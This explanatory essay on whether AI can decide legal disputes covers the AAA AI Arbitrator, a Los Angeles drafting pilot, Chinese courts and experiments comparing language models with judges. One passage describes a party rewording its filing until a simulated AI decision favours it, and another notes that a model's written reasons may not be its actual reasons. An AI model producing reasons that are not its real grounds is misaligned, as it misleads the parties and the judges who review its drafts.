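# Can machines decide legal disputes? AI judges, AI arbitrators and the demand for human review

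## What does a machine have to do to decide a dispute?

In adjudication, an outsider decides a dispute by finding the facts, applying rules to them and giving a binding result. Judges do this in public courts, while arbitrators do it in private for parties who have agreed to obey them, and their final decision is called an award. For decades, software helped with the paperwork but seldom with the decision. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce written answers, have changed that because most of what a judge or arbitrator produces is text: an account of what happened, a rule, and an argument that leads from both to an order. A model can now draft the whole document in minutes. It is less clear how much of the deciding it has done, since the parties wanted more than a document.

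In an invented case, a builder renovates a house for a fixed price, then claims another 20,000 dollars for a retaining wall in the garden, which the builder says was extra work. The owner says nobody ordered the wall. The evidence is the contract, a string of emails and some photographs. Under the contract, the owner pays for extra work only after ordering it in writing. After the builder warned that the slope was slipping, the owner replied by email, "Fine, do what you have to."

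### The parts of adjudication

The builder and the owner first need a hearing, in which each can present evidence and argument and answer the other's. The legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, treated this as the defining part of adjudication. A judge at a livestock fair may be impartial, but on Fuller's account does not adjudicate, because no institution guarantees the farmers a chance to argue for their cattle. Courts and arbitrators do give that guarantee. It follows that someone impartial has to attend to the arguments, and that the decision must be defensible on general grounds, since there is no point in inviting argument if the decision doesn't even claim to be rational. A farmer who trades potatoes for onions need only say that the trade suited both sides, and a voter need give no reason at all, but an arbitrator who orders the owner to pay 20,000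 dollars must be able to justify the order on such grounds.

Next, the adjudicator has to find the facts to a standard of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the builder must usually show that the builder's version is more likely than not to be true, and loses if the emails leave the matter evenly balanced. The adjudicator often cannot know what happened, and does not need to, but must judge soundly how much the evidence proves and who loses if it is inconclusive. The adjudicator then identifies the rule, including whether the written-order clause holds and whether an owner can give up its protection, applies it to the facts and writes reasons. The last part is enforcement, in which officials can take the money if the owner will not pay. An owner who thinks the decision is wrong may be able to appeal to a higher court.

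Anyone can give a language model the contract and the emails and get back findings, a rule and reasons, possibly excellent ones, but the owner will owe nothing as a result. The guaranteed hearing at the start and the enforceable order at the end come from an institution, and a machine has them only if a legislature, a court or the parties provide for them. Judges also do a good deal besides adjudicating. Sourdin's *Judge v robot?* counts case management, settlement and public education among their activities, so even a machine that adjudicated well would do only part of a judge's job.

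### Questions of law and questions of fact

In *Southam* (1997), excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished three kinds of question. Questions of law are about what the correct legal test is, questions of fact are about what actually took place, and mixed questions are about whether the facts satisfy the test. The builder's claim raises all three.

| Question in the builder's case | Kind |
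|---|---|
| Did the builder build the wall, and what did it cost? | Fact |
| Who wrote the email, and what had the builder told the owner by then? | Fact |
| Does an email count as writing? | Law |
| Can an owner lose the clause's protection by silently watching the work go on? | Law |
| Was "Fine, do what you have to" an order for this wall? | Mixed |
| What does the contract mean by extra work? | Mixed in Canada, law in England |

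The photographs help with the cost and existence of the wall and hardly at all with who asked for it.

Courts disagree about whether interpreting a contract is a question of law. In *Sattva* (2014), as the law firm Osler explains in *Supreme Court of Canada limits the right to appeal*, the Canadian court classed it as a mixed question of fact and law, because the reader has to consider the circumstances in which the parties wrote the contract. English courts class it as a question of law. The English judgment in *BTP Tioxide* (1981), which Alexi quotes in *What is the test for determining whether a written contract is a question of law?*, traces this rule to the time when juries heard civil cases and some jurors could not read. The classification matters because many appeals can be brought only on questions of law. It also affects claims about machines, since anyone who reports that a machine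 is good at "law" has to say whether that includes interpreting contracts.

### Courts and arbitrators

If the builder sues, the state supplies the judge, and the owner has to answer the claim, willing or not. The judgment is normally public. If a higher court takes the case, its reading of the clause becomes a precedent, which lower courts must follow in other people's disputes. A party who loses because the judge got the law wrong can generally appeal on that ground.

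An arbitrator has power only because both sides agreed to it, often in a clause they signed long before the dispute. The usual template for national arbitration laws is the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (1985), wrote. It lets the parties choose the procedure, as long as the arbitrator treats them equally and gives each a full opportunity to present its case. They may skip the oral hearing and have the arbitrator decide on documents alone. They may also choose which country's law applies, or authorise the arbitrator to decide by fairness instead of law. The arbitrator must sign a written award and must give reasons, unless the parties have agreed to do without them. Courts then enforce the award. The losing party's only recourse is to ask a court to set it aside (cancel it) within three months.

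Courts can set aside an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds. For the United States, the U.S. Code (2024), in *Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing*, lists four: corruption or fraud in obtaining the award, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear pertinent evidence, and arbitrators exceeding their powers. Getting the law wrong is not one of them. *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013), in the Supreme Court of the United States, shows how little this leaves for a court to do. John Sutter, a paediatrician, accused a health insurer of failing to pay doctors fully and promptly, and wanted to bring the claim on behalf of a class of them. The contract did not mention class claims, but the arbitrator read its general wording as allowing them. The insurer argued that this was a bad misreading. The Court declined to consider whether it was. Because the arbitrator had at least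 been interpreting the contract, the reading stood "however good, bad, or ugly", and the risk of mistakes was "the price of agreeing to arbitration". If a judge misreads the builder's written-order clause, the losing party can expect a correction on appeal, but the same mistake by an arbitrator would stand and cost that party 20,000 dollars.

This makes arbitration the easier place to introduce a machine. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh thought that AI judges in the ordinary federal courts would require a constitutional amendment, while two businesses that value time and money over human empathy need only sign a contract. He imagined a consumer group and a business group agreeing on test cases and acceptable results, then endorsing only a program that passed. Broyde and Mei, in *Don't Kill the Baby!* (2024), argue that the US Federal Arbitration Act already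 lets parties choose an AI arbitrator, and that arbitration should be the testing ground for courts. An arbitration award also sets no precedent, so a bad one hurts only the people who agreed to the process.

But employees and consumers often accept an arbitration clause without choosing it, and lawyers for workers already think employment arbitration favors employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to learn how often arbitrators use AI. Courts review awards only on narrow grounds, so a misreading can stand whether a human or a machine made it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award's enforceability is questionable if no human signs off on it.

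### Three kinds of machine

The oldest kind of program runs on fixed rules. Experts write the law out as a tree of questions, the user answers them, and the program follows the branches to a result. Sourdin describes one in Mexico, Expertius, which advises judges and clerks on whether a claimant is eligible for a pension. Such a program always gives the same result for the same inputs, and anyone can trace how it got there. But it has trouble with the first question in the builder's claim, whether the owner ordered the work in writing, because someone has to enter yes or no and the parties disagree about which is true.

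A statistical score uses records of past cases to estimate how likely something is, typically that a defendant on bail will miss a court date or that a prisoner on parole will offend again. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on these scores, found that they have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. For the builder, a score might show that, say, four in ten claims like this one succeed, which would be useful in settlement talks. But it would not show whether this owner ordered this wall, and it would give the owner no argument to answer.

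Language models take in the contract, the emails and both sides' arguments as ordinary prose and write out findings and reasons. Because nobody has to convert the dispute into structured data first, these systems have made machine adjudication in general a practical question, which older systems did not. Volokh, writing before language models could do this work, imagined two machine judges. Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them, while Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. Present models are closer to Robby, since they don't work by stepping through stated rules. Volokh thought the difference should not matter if expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to the rules than Hal's. It matters more to someone who wants the written reasons to be the actual reasons, and Volokh conceded that they might not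 be.

### A ladder of automation

The same software can do very little of the deciding or all of it. The imagined futures that *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) analyses run from case overviews for judges to AI judges that issue binding rulings. In the builder's case the steps would look like this:

1. Research aid: the arbitrator asks for cases on written-order clauses, reads them and does everything else.
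2. Summary: the machine turns two hundred emails into a two-page chronology. If it leaves out the owner's "Fine", the arbitrator may never see it.
3. Draft decision: the machine writes the award for the arbitrator to rework, sometimes for a result the arbitrator has already chosen and sometimes for one it proposes.
4. Decision with human final review: the machine's decision binds nobody until a person with power to change it approves it.
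5. Decision with appeal to a human: the machine's decision binds the builder and the owner unless one of them objects, and only then does a person look.
6. Decision with no human: the machine's decision ends the matter.

The same file can be a draft that proposes the result or a decision that awaits approval, depending on how much thinking the arbitrator does before signing. Nobody can tell from the signed award how much that was. The move from final review to appeal is easier to see and probably matters more, because a person no longer looks at every case, only at those where the loser suspects an error and can afford to appeal.

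Most current use of AI is on the lower steps of the ladder. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey in which more than 60 percent of the 112 American federal judges who responded reported using some AI tool in judicial work, and 30 percent reported using AI for legal research. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration, has reached the step of human final review. Its AI Arbitrator produces a draft that becomes an award only when a human arbitrator reviews, signs and issues it, according to the association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator*. Official guidance for courts advises caution about the upper steps. *Appendix C* to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's work on AI in courts records guidelines under which judges must never delegate their decision-making authority to AI, and CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence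 in courts* describes a framework centred on human judgement.

Volokh's argument for giving machines a larger role compares them to associates in a law firm. Partners check every brief an associate writes until they trust the associate's judgement, then promote the associate and stop checking. A program whose drafts judges almost never revise could be promoted in the same way. This works only if the judges left the drafts alone because the drafts were right, not because checking them was tedious.

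### What "as well as a judge" can mean

To "decide a dispute" may mean to get the law right. It may mean to be consistent, so that two owners with the same clause and the same emails get the same answer. Some people use the phrase to mean that the parties, including the loser, accept the result as fair. It may also mean that a long run of such decisions would keep the law sound, which can't be judged from a single case.

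The builder's claim shows that a decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. A program that rejects every claim for extras that lacks a document headed "Order" is consistent. But in a country where an owner can lose the clause's protection by conduct, it will wrongly reject claims where the owner has done so. The builder might also accept a mistaken award after a patient hearing but resent a correct one that arrived in four seconds.

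Fuller used the example of a railway to show how a decision can affect the law over time. A court holds the railway company negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing. If nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others, the ruling implies that the company should build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during construction might then kill more people than the underpasses save. The court heard only from the injured person and the railway, and neither had reason to bring up the rest of the line. Fuller's remedy was to let later judges reinterpret the precedent as such consequences came to light. A machine that applied every precedent literally would score well for consistency but could not reinterpret precedents in this way.

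In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman predicted that AI adjudication would shift people's values from "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretionary moral judgement, toward a more standardised "codified justice". If they are right, machines will seem better at deciding disputes partly because people have come to value what machines do well.

Because lawyers disagree about what makes a decision correct, Volokh proposed testing a program by how well its opinions persuade, reasoning that a reader who is truly persuaded has concluded that the decision is correct. In his test, the program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads them without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average human does. A program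 could also use persuasiveness to choose its results. For each possible result *r*, it would write the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, estimate how persuasive that opinion is, *P(M(r))*, and pick the result with the highest score.

Asking a panel of retired judges whether an opinion is persuasive is a reasonable test of legal correctness, and it may be hard to improve on where experts disagree. It is less useful for judging other qualities of a decision. A panel reading one opinion at a time won't notice that the program wrote an equally persuasive opinion the other way yesterday, on an identical clause. An opinion that persuades retired judges may not persuade the builder who lost. An argument can also persuade today but work badly in ten years, a concern Volokh addresses separately.

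Volokh's test changes for findings of fact, because a finding that the owner ordered the wall is worthless if the owner did not, however well argued it is. The contestants would get recorded testimony and documents from cases in which the organisers can be confident of the truth, for instance because decisive evidence surfaced later. The program would have to identify the truth at least as well as the human judges.

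## Where do machines already decide disputes or draft the decisions?

Machines already draft decisions in arbitration and in several courts, but as of December 2026 a person almost always has to sign a decision before it binds anybody. Software that resolves disputes by itself mostly handles refunds on online marketplaces, and few people would call those outcomes judgments. The best-documented drafting system is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which opened on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no witnesses. Because the association publishes its rules, a reader can follow the builder's claim for the retaining wall through the system.

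### The builder's claim in the AI Arbitrator

The builder files the claim on the American Arbitration Association's online platform and pays $2,500, an eighth of the sum in dispute, to cover the association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The owner has ten business days to agree. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), if the owner refuses, the builder gets the money back, and the case goes to the association's traditional arbitration if the contract calls for that. So an ordinary arbitration clause can force the owner to arbitrate, but not to use the machine.

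Both sides then put their case in writing. The builder sends a statement with the contract, emails and photographs, the owner answers, and the builder may reply. Each step has a limit of ten business days. There is no hearing, and neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions. As the material comes in, the software summarises each side's claims and exhibits, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate.

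The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose any interest or relationship that might raise doubts about impartiality. If a party objects on that ground, the association removes the arbitrator and the software picks another. Next, in the order given by the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the parties receive a summary of the whole case and comment on it for the arbitrator. If the summary's timeline wrongly puts the owner's "Fine, do what you have to" before the builder's warning about the slope, the owner can point out the error at this stage.

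After that, the parties see nothing until the award. The arbitrator reviews and edits the machine's account of the key issues, which here would include whether an email counts as a written order. The software analyses each issue, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the software drafts an award with brief reasons and any damages. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The parties see neither the issue analysis nor the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, so the owner can correct the machine's account of what the owner argued but cannot answer its reasons for rejecting the argument. Only the arbitrator can catch a bad inference before the award goes out. Afterwards, even the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

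Under the rules, the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", and the arbitrator sees a proposed result while finishing the work. Yet the association's public descriptions sometimes give the system a smaller role than it would have under human final review, presenting it as a tool that analyses and summarises but makes no case decisions. One advantage of the system is that the arbitrator can shape the issues before the draft is written, which allows more influence over the result than reviewing a finished award would.

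Under the association's general guidance of March 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), arbitrators should check AI output against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision. It is less clear how much checking this requires when an arbitrator has two hundred emails and a neat summary of them. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticises the association for giving no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. Once the arbitrator has signed the award, only a court can overrule it, on the same narrow grounds as any other award.

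### Claimed savings and missing error rates

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. During 2025 a group of construction lawyers tested its output and the logic of each step. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, the arbitrator Mike Pipkin, a member of the group, recalls that the developers took up the group's comments week after week, and that this turned scepticism into trust. The account contains no numbers, and it is not independent, since the association now lists Pipkin among the system's arbitrators.

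The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI arbitrator saves 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time for documents-only cases. These figures deserve less weight than they usually get. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association published in October 2025, before the system had opened to real cases, already gave the same time saving and a cost saving of "35% or greater", and attributed both to early testing.

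The figures also fit poorly with another claim by the association, reported by Bloomberg Government, that case time can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45. That would be a cut of 40 to 50 percent, about twice as large. And if the builder and the owner use all the time the rules allow, the owner's decision to take part and the three rounds of submissions alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The shorter times must assume that parties file early or that the count of days starts late. The system plausibly still saves time, since the arbitrator begins with organised summaries instead of a pile of documents, but nobody outside the association can yet say how much.

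The AI Arbitrator also has very little track record to measure. It had one case on its docket in February 2026, according to *The surprising case for AI judges*, The Verge's interview with Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive. The association's rules, announcements and explanatory pages include neither a later count nor the number of awards issued. For comparison, the association has administered more than eight million cases of all kinds since 1926.

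There is also no published error rate, or figure for how often arbitrators change the drafts. The closest substitute is the association's remark, reported in *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), that human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the AI as with one another. How reassuring that is depends very much on which cases they disagree about. Suppose two arbitrators would disagree in one case out of five, always over vague emails like the owner's. No one should want a machine that matched that rate by getting all the vague emails right but misreading a fifth of the plain contracts.

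*The AI Arbitrator*, a supportive article published on the American Arbitration Association's website in May 2026, presents the system as an experiment, arguing that the only way to learn whether AI can decide any arbitral disputes now is to try. It expects the human arbitrators to be especially vigilant because they know they are taking part in something important, and it accepts that courts will need proof that the results are right. The case for experimenting is good, but the results have to be reported, and vigilance in the first few awards would be little evidence of how carefully arbitrators will read the five-hundredth.

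### New dispute types and a rehearsal for one side

The association limited the AI Arbitrator to construction disputes until at least spring 2026. By December it had added commercial disputes, but still only two-party cases decided on documents alone. It expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases eventually, according to Bloomberg Government. The tool still excludes cases with live witnesses or complex facts, for which the association calls it "not suitable", according to a May 2026 briefing by the law firm Dechert. Other large institutions have not followed, and the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce and of the London and Singapore arbitration centres contain no express provisions on AI.

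The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, on 4 March for documents-only commercial and construction disputes. One party uploads its side of the story and receives a simulated decision, produced with the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator's. The opponent takes no part and the result binds nobody, so the simulator does not decide disputes and has no place on the ladder. The association broadly intends it to encourage settlement. For example, a builder who sees the simulated claim fail might settle for 5,000 dollars instead of pursuing the case.

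The Simulator could affect the real proceeding too. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to organise their submissions for "AI readability" and suggests using the Simulator for trial runs. A party could rewrite its statement until the simulated decision came out in its favour, then file that version against an opponent who had never used the Simulator. Lawyers have always tried out arguments on colleagues, but they could not try them out on the arbitrator. Nobody has published a test of how much the simulated result changes when a party rewords its statement without changing the evidence.

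### Tentative rulings in Los Angeles

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave half a dozen civil judges access to a program called Learned Hand. The court is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers, and receives about 1.2 million cases a year. The program condenses hundreds of pages of motions and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of the judge's writing to match their style, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). In California, a tentative ruling is a judge's provisional decision on a motion, which the parties can normally read before the hearing and argue against.

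The pilot runs until early 2027. Infobae's *Jueces de Los Ángeles implementan inteligencia artificial para agilizar fallos* (2026) reports that for now it covers civil matters, mainly motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute) and class action settlements. The contract, worth about $314,000, also sets out how testing could expand to criminal, family and probate cases. Officials would not describe in detail how they will judge whether that expansion is safe, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

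Judges in the pilot must review and edit each draft before adopting it. In Learned Hand's announcement, the court's executive officer described the exploration as "administrative or research support", and the presiding judge promised that judges would still make the decisions. These statements are hard to reconcile with a program that drafts rulings. The program is on the third or fourth step of the ladder, depending on whether the judge formed a view of the motion before opening the draft.

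Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, also objected to using AI to generate rulings. He thought it could help with repetitive motions that cite the same cases, but called its use for rulings "problematic" because a tentative ruling that arrives before the judge has taken a position greatly influences that position. Hochman was speaking from experience of human clerks, who have long drafted rulings for judges. His objection therefore applies to much of what courts already do, as the pilot's defenders point out. The court's spokesman compared the software to research attorneys and law clerks. A judge can question a clerk about a draft and learn over the years where that clerk tends to make mistakes, but a program's weaknesses are harder to learn because the program changes with every release.

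Unlike parties before the AI Arbitrator, parties in Los Angeles can contest the tentative ruling, including its reasons, before it becomes final, and they can appeal if the judge gets the law wrong. But they may not know that a machine drafted the tentative ruling. Under state rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of AI, but they are not yet required to do so systematically.

The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May 2026. Its software links each output to the source in the case file and runs several verification passes, which should make the output easier for a judge to check. Other courts already use the software. In Riverside County, lawyers on the court's staff use it mainly for research memos, under a $10,000 agreement. The Michigan Supreme Court has used it since the summer of 2025 to review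 applications for permission to appeal in both criminal and civil cases. When a state's highest court refuses permission, the case is usually over.

### What American federal judges report

Announced pilots don't show how judges use AI on their own. The best evidence on that is the random-sample survey of federal judges that produced the figures in the previous section, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sampled 502 judges from a list of 1,738, keeping the list's proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges. They sent the survey in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3 percent) replied.

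Most respondents who use AI use it infrequently. Only 22.4 percent reported using any AI tool weekly or daily, while 19.6 percent said monthly, 19.6 percent said rarely and 38.4 percent said never. Judges favoured AI features in established legal research services over general chatbots. After legal research, their most common use was reviewing documents, at 15.5 percent. Other chambers staff used AI somewhat more for both, at 39.8 percent for research and 16.7 percent for document review.

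When AI is used in such limited ways, a judge can ignore its output. Rules on AI vary between chambers. About a third of judges permit or encourage its use, 20.4 percent formally prohibit it, 17.6 percent discourage it without banning it, and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Nearly half of judges said their court administration had offered no training.

The answers may not represent all federal judges. With 112 replies, chance alone could move the share of users by about nine percentage points either way. The larger worry is that 390 judges did not answer. The true share of users in the sample could be anywhere from about 14 percent, if none of those judges uses AI, to above 90 percent, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who feel awkward about using AI had a reason not to reply. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts. The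 survey is also a year old, and AI has developed quickly since then.

Private use can go well beyond research. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a losing party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, but the court dismissed the challenge without ruling on whether the arbitrator had done so.

### Chinese courts

China uses language models in routine case handling on a larger scale. In June 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, a city of about 17 million people, introduced a system that assists with 85 steps of a case, from filing to drafting the judgment. Under guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued to all courts in December 2022, such systems may not decide cases in place of a judge, their output may be used only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment.

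Formally, Shenzhen's system produces drafts, which the judge can overrule and a higher court can correct. But a judge's freedom to overrule a machine also depends on the consequences of doing so. Some Chinese courts run software that compares a judge's draft with the outcomes of similar cases and alerts supervisors when the draft departs too far from them. The judge still makes the final decision, but may have to explain it to a superior. That could restrain an arbitrary judge, but it could also make the typical result the safe one to sign, even in an unusual case. Requiring humans to make the final decision does not remove that pressure.

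### The robot judge that Estonia did not build

People often cite Estonia as the country where AI decides small claims. The claim dates from March 2019, when the magazine *Wired* reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for disputes under 7,000 euros. The parties would upload their documents, the AI would decide, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. That would have put a national court system on the fifth step of the ladder, above anything in Los Angeles or Shenzhen.

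The ministry denied the story in February 2022, in a notice headed "Estonia does not develop AI Judge". It said there had been no such project, or even an ambition for one, in the Estonian public sector. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps to relieve judges and court staff. Estonia's courts are highly digital, which probably helped the story spread, but a claim filed and processed by computer can still be decided by a human judge.

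### Disputes that end without a human

A few businesses have tried to sell arbitration without a human decision-maker. In January 2025 a start-up called Fortuna Arbitration announced Arbitrus.ai, which its founders described as the first end-to-end AI arbitration system, at a tenth of the usual cost. According to LawSites' *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025), the developers had tested it on 100 hypothetical scenarios and reported no hallucinations and complete coverage of the issues. Those results don't show whether the decisions were right, because an award can discuss every issue, cite only real cases and still give the money to the wrong party. If both parties have agreed to a decision without a human, only a court can overrule it.

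The online marketplace eBay is often said to resolve 60 million disputes a year with software, 90 percent of them without human involvement. Both figures come from Colin Rule, who directed online dispute resolution at eBay and its then subsidiary PayPal from 2003 to 2011, so they describe a system older than language models. They also cover disputes that ended, a much larger group than those a machine decided. A buyer whose parcel had not arrived picked the problem from a menu and stated a preferred remedy. The software passed this on to the seller, suggested common solutions and tracked the deadlines. If the two could not agree, the buyer could ask eBay to decide. The 90 percent therefore consists largely of negotiations conducted through software, and it is poor evidence that machines can adjudicate.

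Marketplaces do use software to decide disputes in a narrower sense. When a platform automatically refunds a buyer because the seller has not shown proof of delivery by the deadline, a program has applied a rule to a fact and moved the money. Fixed rules are enough here because a tracking number can show whether the item was delivered. This kind of refund belongs on the fifth step if the seller can ask an employee to look again. A buyer who loses may also be able to have the card company reverse the payment, or can go to a small-claims court if the platform's terms allow it, though few people will do that over a 30-dollar purchase.

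Language models could extend this to disputes with messier evidence, but one experiment suggests that platforms would have to watch for changes in outcomes when a model is updated. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes how researchers gave 99 disputes between consumers and platforms to two successive versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The versions agreed on 88. Ten of the 11 results that changed went from a win for the consumer to a win for the platform, and the platform's success rate rose from 86 to 95 percent. The newer version was stricter about requiring claimants to prove their case from the documents. A human adjudicator might defend either approach, but across a million disputes, a shift of that size would mean that about 90,000 more consumers lost their claims, even though nobody had presented the update as a change in the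 rules.

The AI Arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models and could in principle change in the same way. Under the association's rules, the edition in force on the day of filing governs the builder's case, but the rules do not specify which version of the software applies.

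## When the law gives a clear answer, do machines find it more often than judges?

In the most directly relevant experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while American federal judges did so 52 percent of the time. The gap is large, but the experiment used eight versions of one invented car accident, and slightly older models did badly when they had to write a whole judgment. How to interpret the gap also depends on what one expects of judges, who are less consistent than many litigants would hope.

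### How consistent judges are

Some courts assign asylum cases to judges at random. Over many cases, each judge should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in how often judges grant asylum must come mostly from the judges. *Man and Machine* reports that studies using this random assignment found extreme variation between judges. The review also cites evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to refuse a claim after granting several, as if a refusal were due. In experiments with written cases, judges also show anchoring, setting their own figure closer to a number they have just seen. If the builder opened by demanding 60,000 dollars for the retaining wall instead of 20,000, anchoring could raise the award even though the wall cost the same.

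In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program to estimate the risk that a defendant awaiting trial would miss court or commit a crime, then compared its estimates with judges' decisions. The judges released defendants with a 75 percent risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released risky people with minor charges and jailed safer people with serious charges. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it would have copied their general policy without their inconsistency from case to case. A later analysis of the same data estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk.

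But the same review also describes a study in which a widely used American risk score misclassified defendants more often than judges did. Judges can also differ without being in error. A lenient judge and a strict one may both read the evidence correctly but disagree about whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release a dangerous one.

Sentencing has the same difficulty, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) therefore used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. Every language model in the study deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the study treats this as evidence of accuracy. But a model can be closer than the judges to their average and still be further from the correct sentence. Suppose three judges would impose two, four and nine years for the same crime, and a model proposes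 six. The model is one year from the five-year average, while the judges are 2.7 years from it on average. If the correct sentence is two years, however, the model is off by four years and the judges by only three on average. A model that stays near the average would make sentences more predictable, which is worth having, but not necessarily more accurate.

### A war-crimes appeal

To test whether a machine follows the law better than judges, researchers need a case in which the law favors one side. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international tribunal, with invented briefs about one easily understandable issue of law. The precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the briefs portrayed the defendant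 either sympathetically or unsympathetically, which had no legal relevance. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions. The judges responded to the defendant's character, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. Law students who took part in the same experiment followed the precedent.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Its decisions followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, as the students' had. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even by telling it to take sympathy into account, as they explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. GPT-4o's answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They call this formalism, which means deciding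 by the stated legal rule alone, even when the facts invite sympathy.

The experiment is better evidence of what influences judges and models than of which of them gets the law right. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent they used as weak, so a judge who was not influenced by it did not clearly make a mistake. Posner and Saran also count only 31 judges, or about eight for each version of the case, so one different vote would shift a group's result by about 12 percentage points.

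### A car accident between two states

The correct answers were clearer in the other experiment. When people from one American state have an accident in another, a court may first have to decide which state's law governs the claim, and each state has its own way of choosing. Wyoming uses an old rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If both drivers come from the same state, that state's law usually applies. A rule like Wyoming's leaves a judge much less to weigh than a standard does. In the builder's contract, the demand for a written order is a rule, and a doctrine that removes an owner's protection because of its unfair conduct would be a standard.

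Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide such a case. They created eight versions by varying the court in which the judge sat, the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy. Leaving sympathy aside, the correct answers were as follows.

| Court | Accident in | Both parties live in | Law that should apply |
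|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

The choice affected the money, because one state's law capped the damages and the other's did not.

In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the problem to several language models and compared the results with those of the 61 judges from the earlier experiment. By the paper's count, the judges followed the law in 52 percent of cases. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed it in every case, under both the rule and the standard, though some of the other models made errors. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

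The judges' score of 52 percent on a choice between two states is close to chance, but they need not have decided at random. A judge who always applied the old rule would be right in both Wyoming versions and wrong in both South Dakota versions, scoring 50 percent. A judge who always picked the law that gave the injured person more would also score 50 percent, since each state's law is correct in half the versions. In a later summary of their findings, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report signs of both habits. Judges who should have used the standard tended to decide by the old rule, and judges under either regime leaned somewhat toward the injured plaintiff. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper also reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap.

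However, the judges in the car-accident experiment did not favour the more sympathetic party. This is evidence against the popular reading of Posner and Saran's work, that human judges depart from the law to favour people they like and machines don't. That pattern did appear in the war-crimes experiment, but the car-accident experiment had almost twice as many judges. In both experiments, the legal materials influenced judges less than lawyers would expect.

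### What a perfect score is worth

The researchers decided which answers counted as correct. *Silicon Formalism* follows Klerman and Spamann in defining an error as a departure from the law, but concedes that a judge who departs from the surface reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives. South Dakota's approach was also somewhat unsettled on one point. A "wrong" answer in the South Dakota versions might therefore be defensible.

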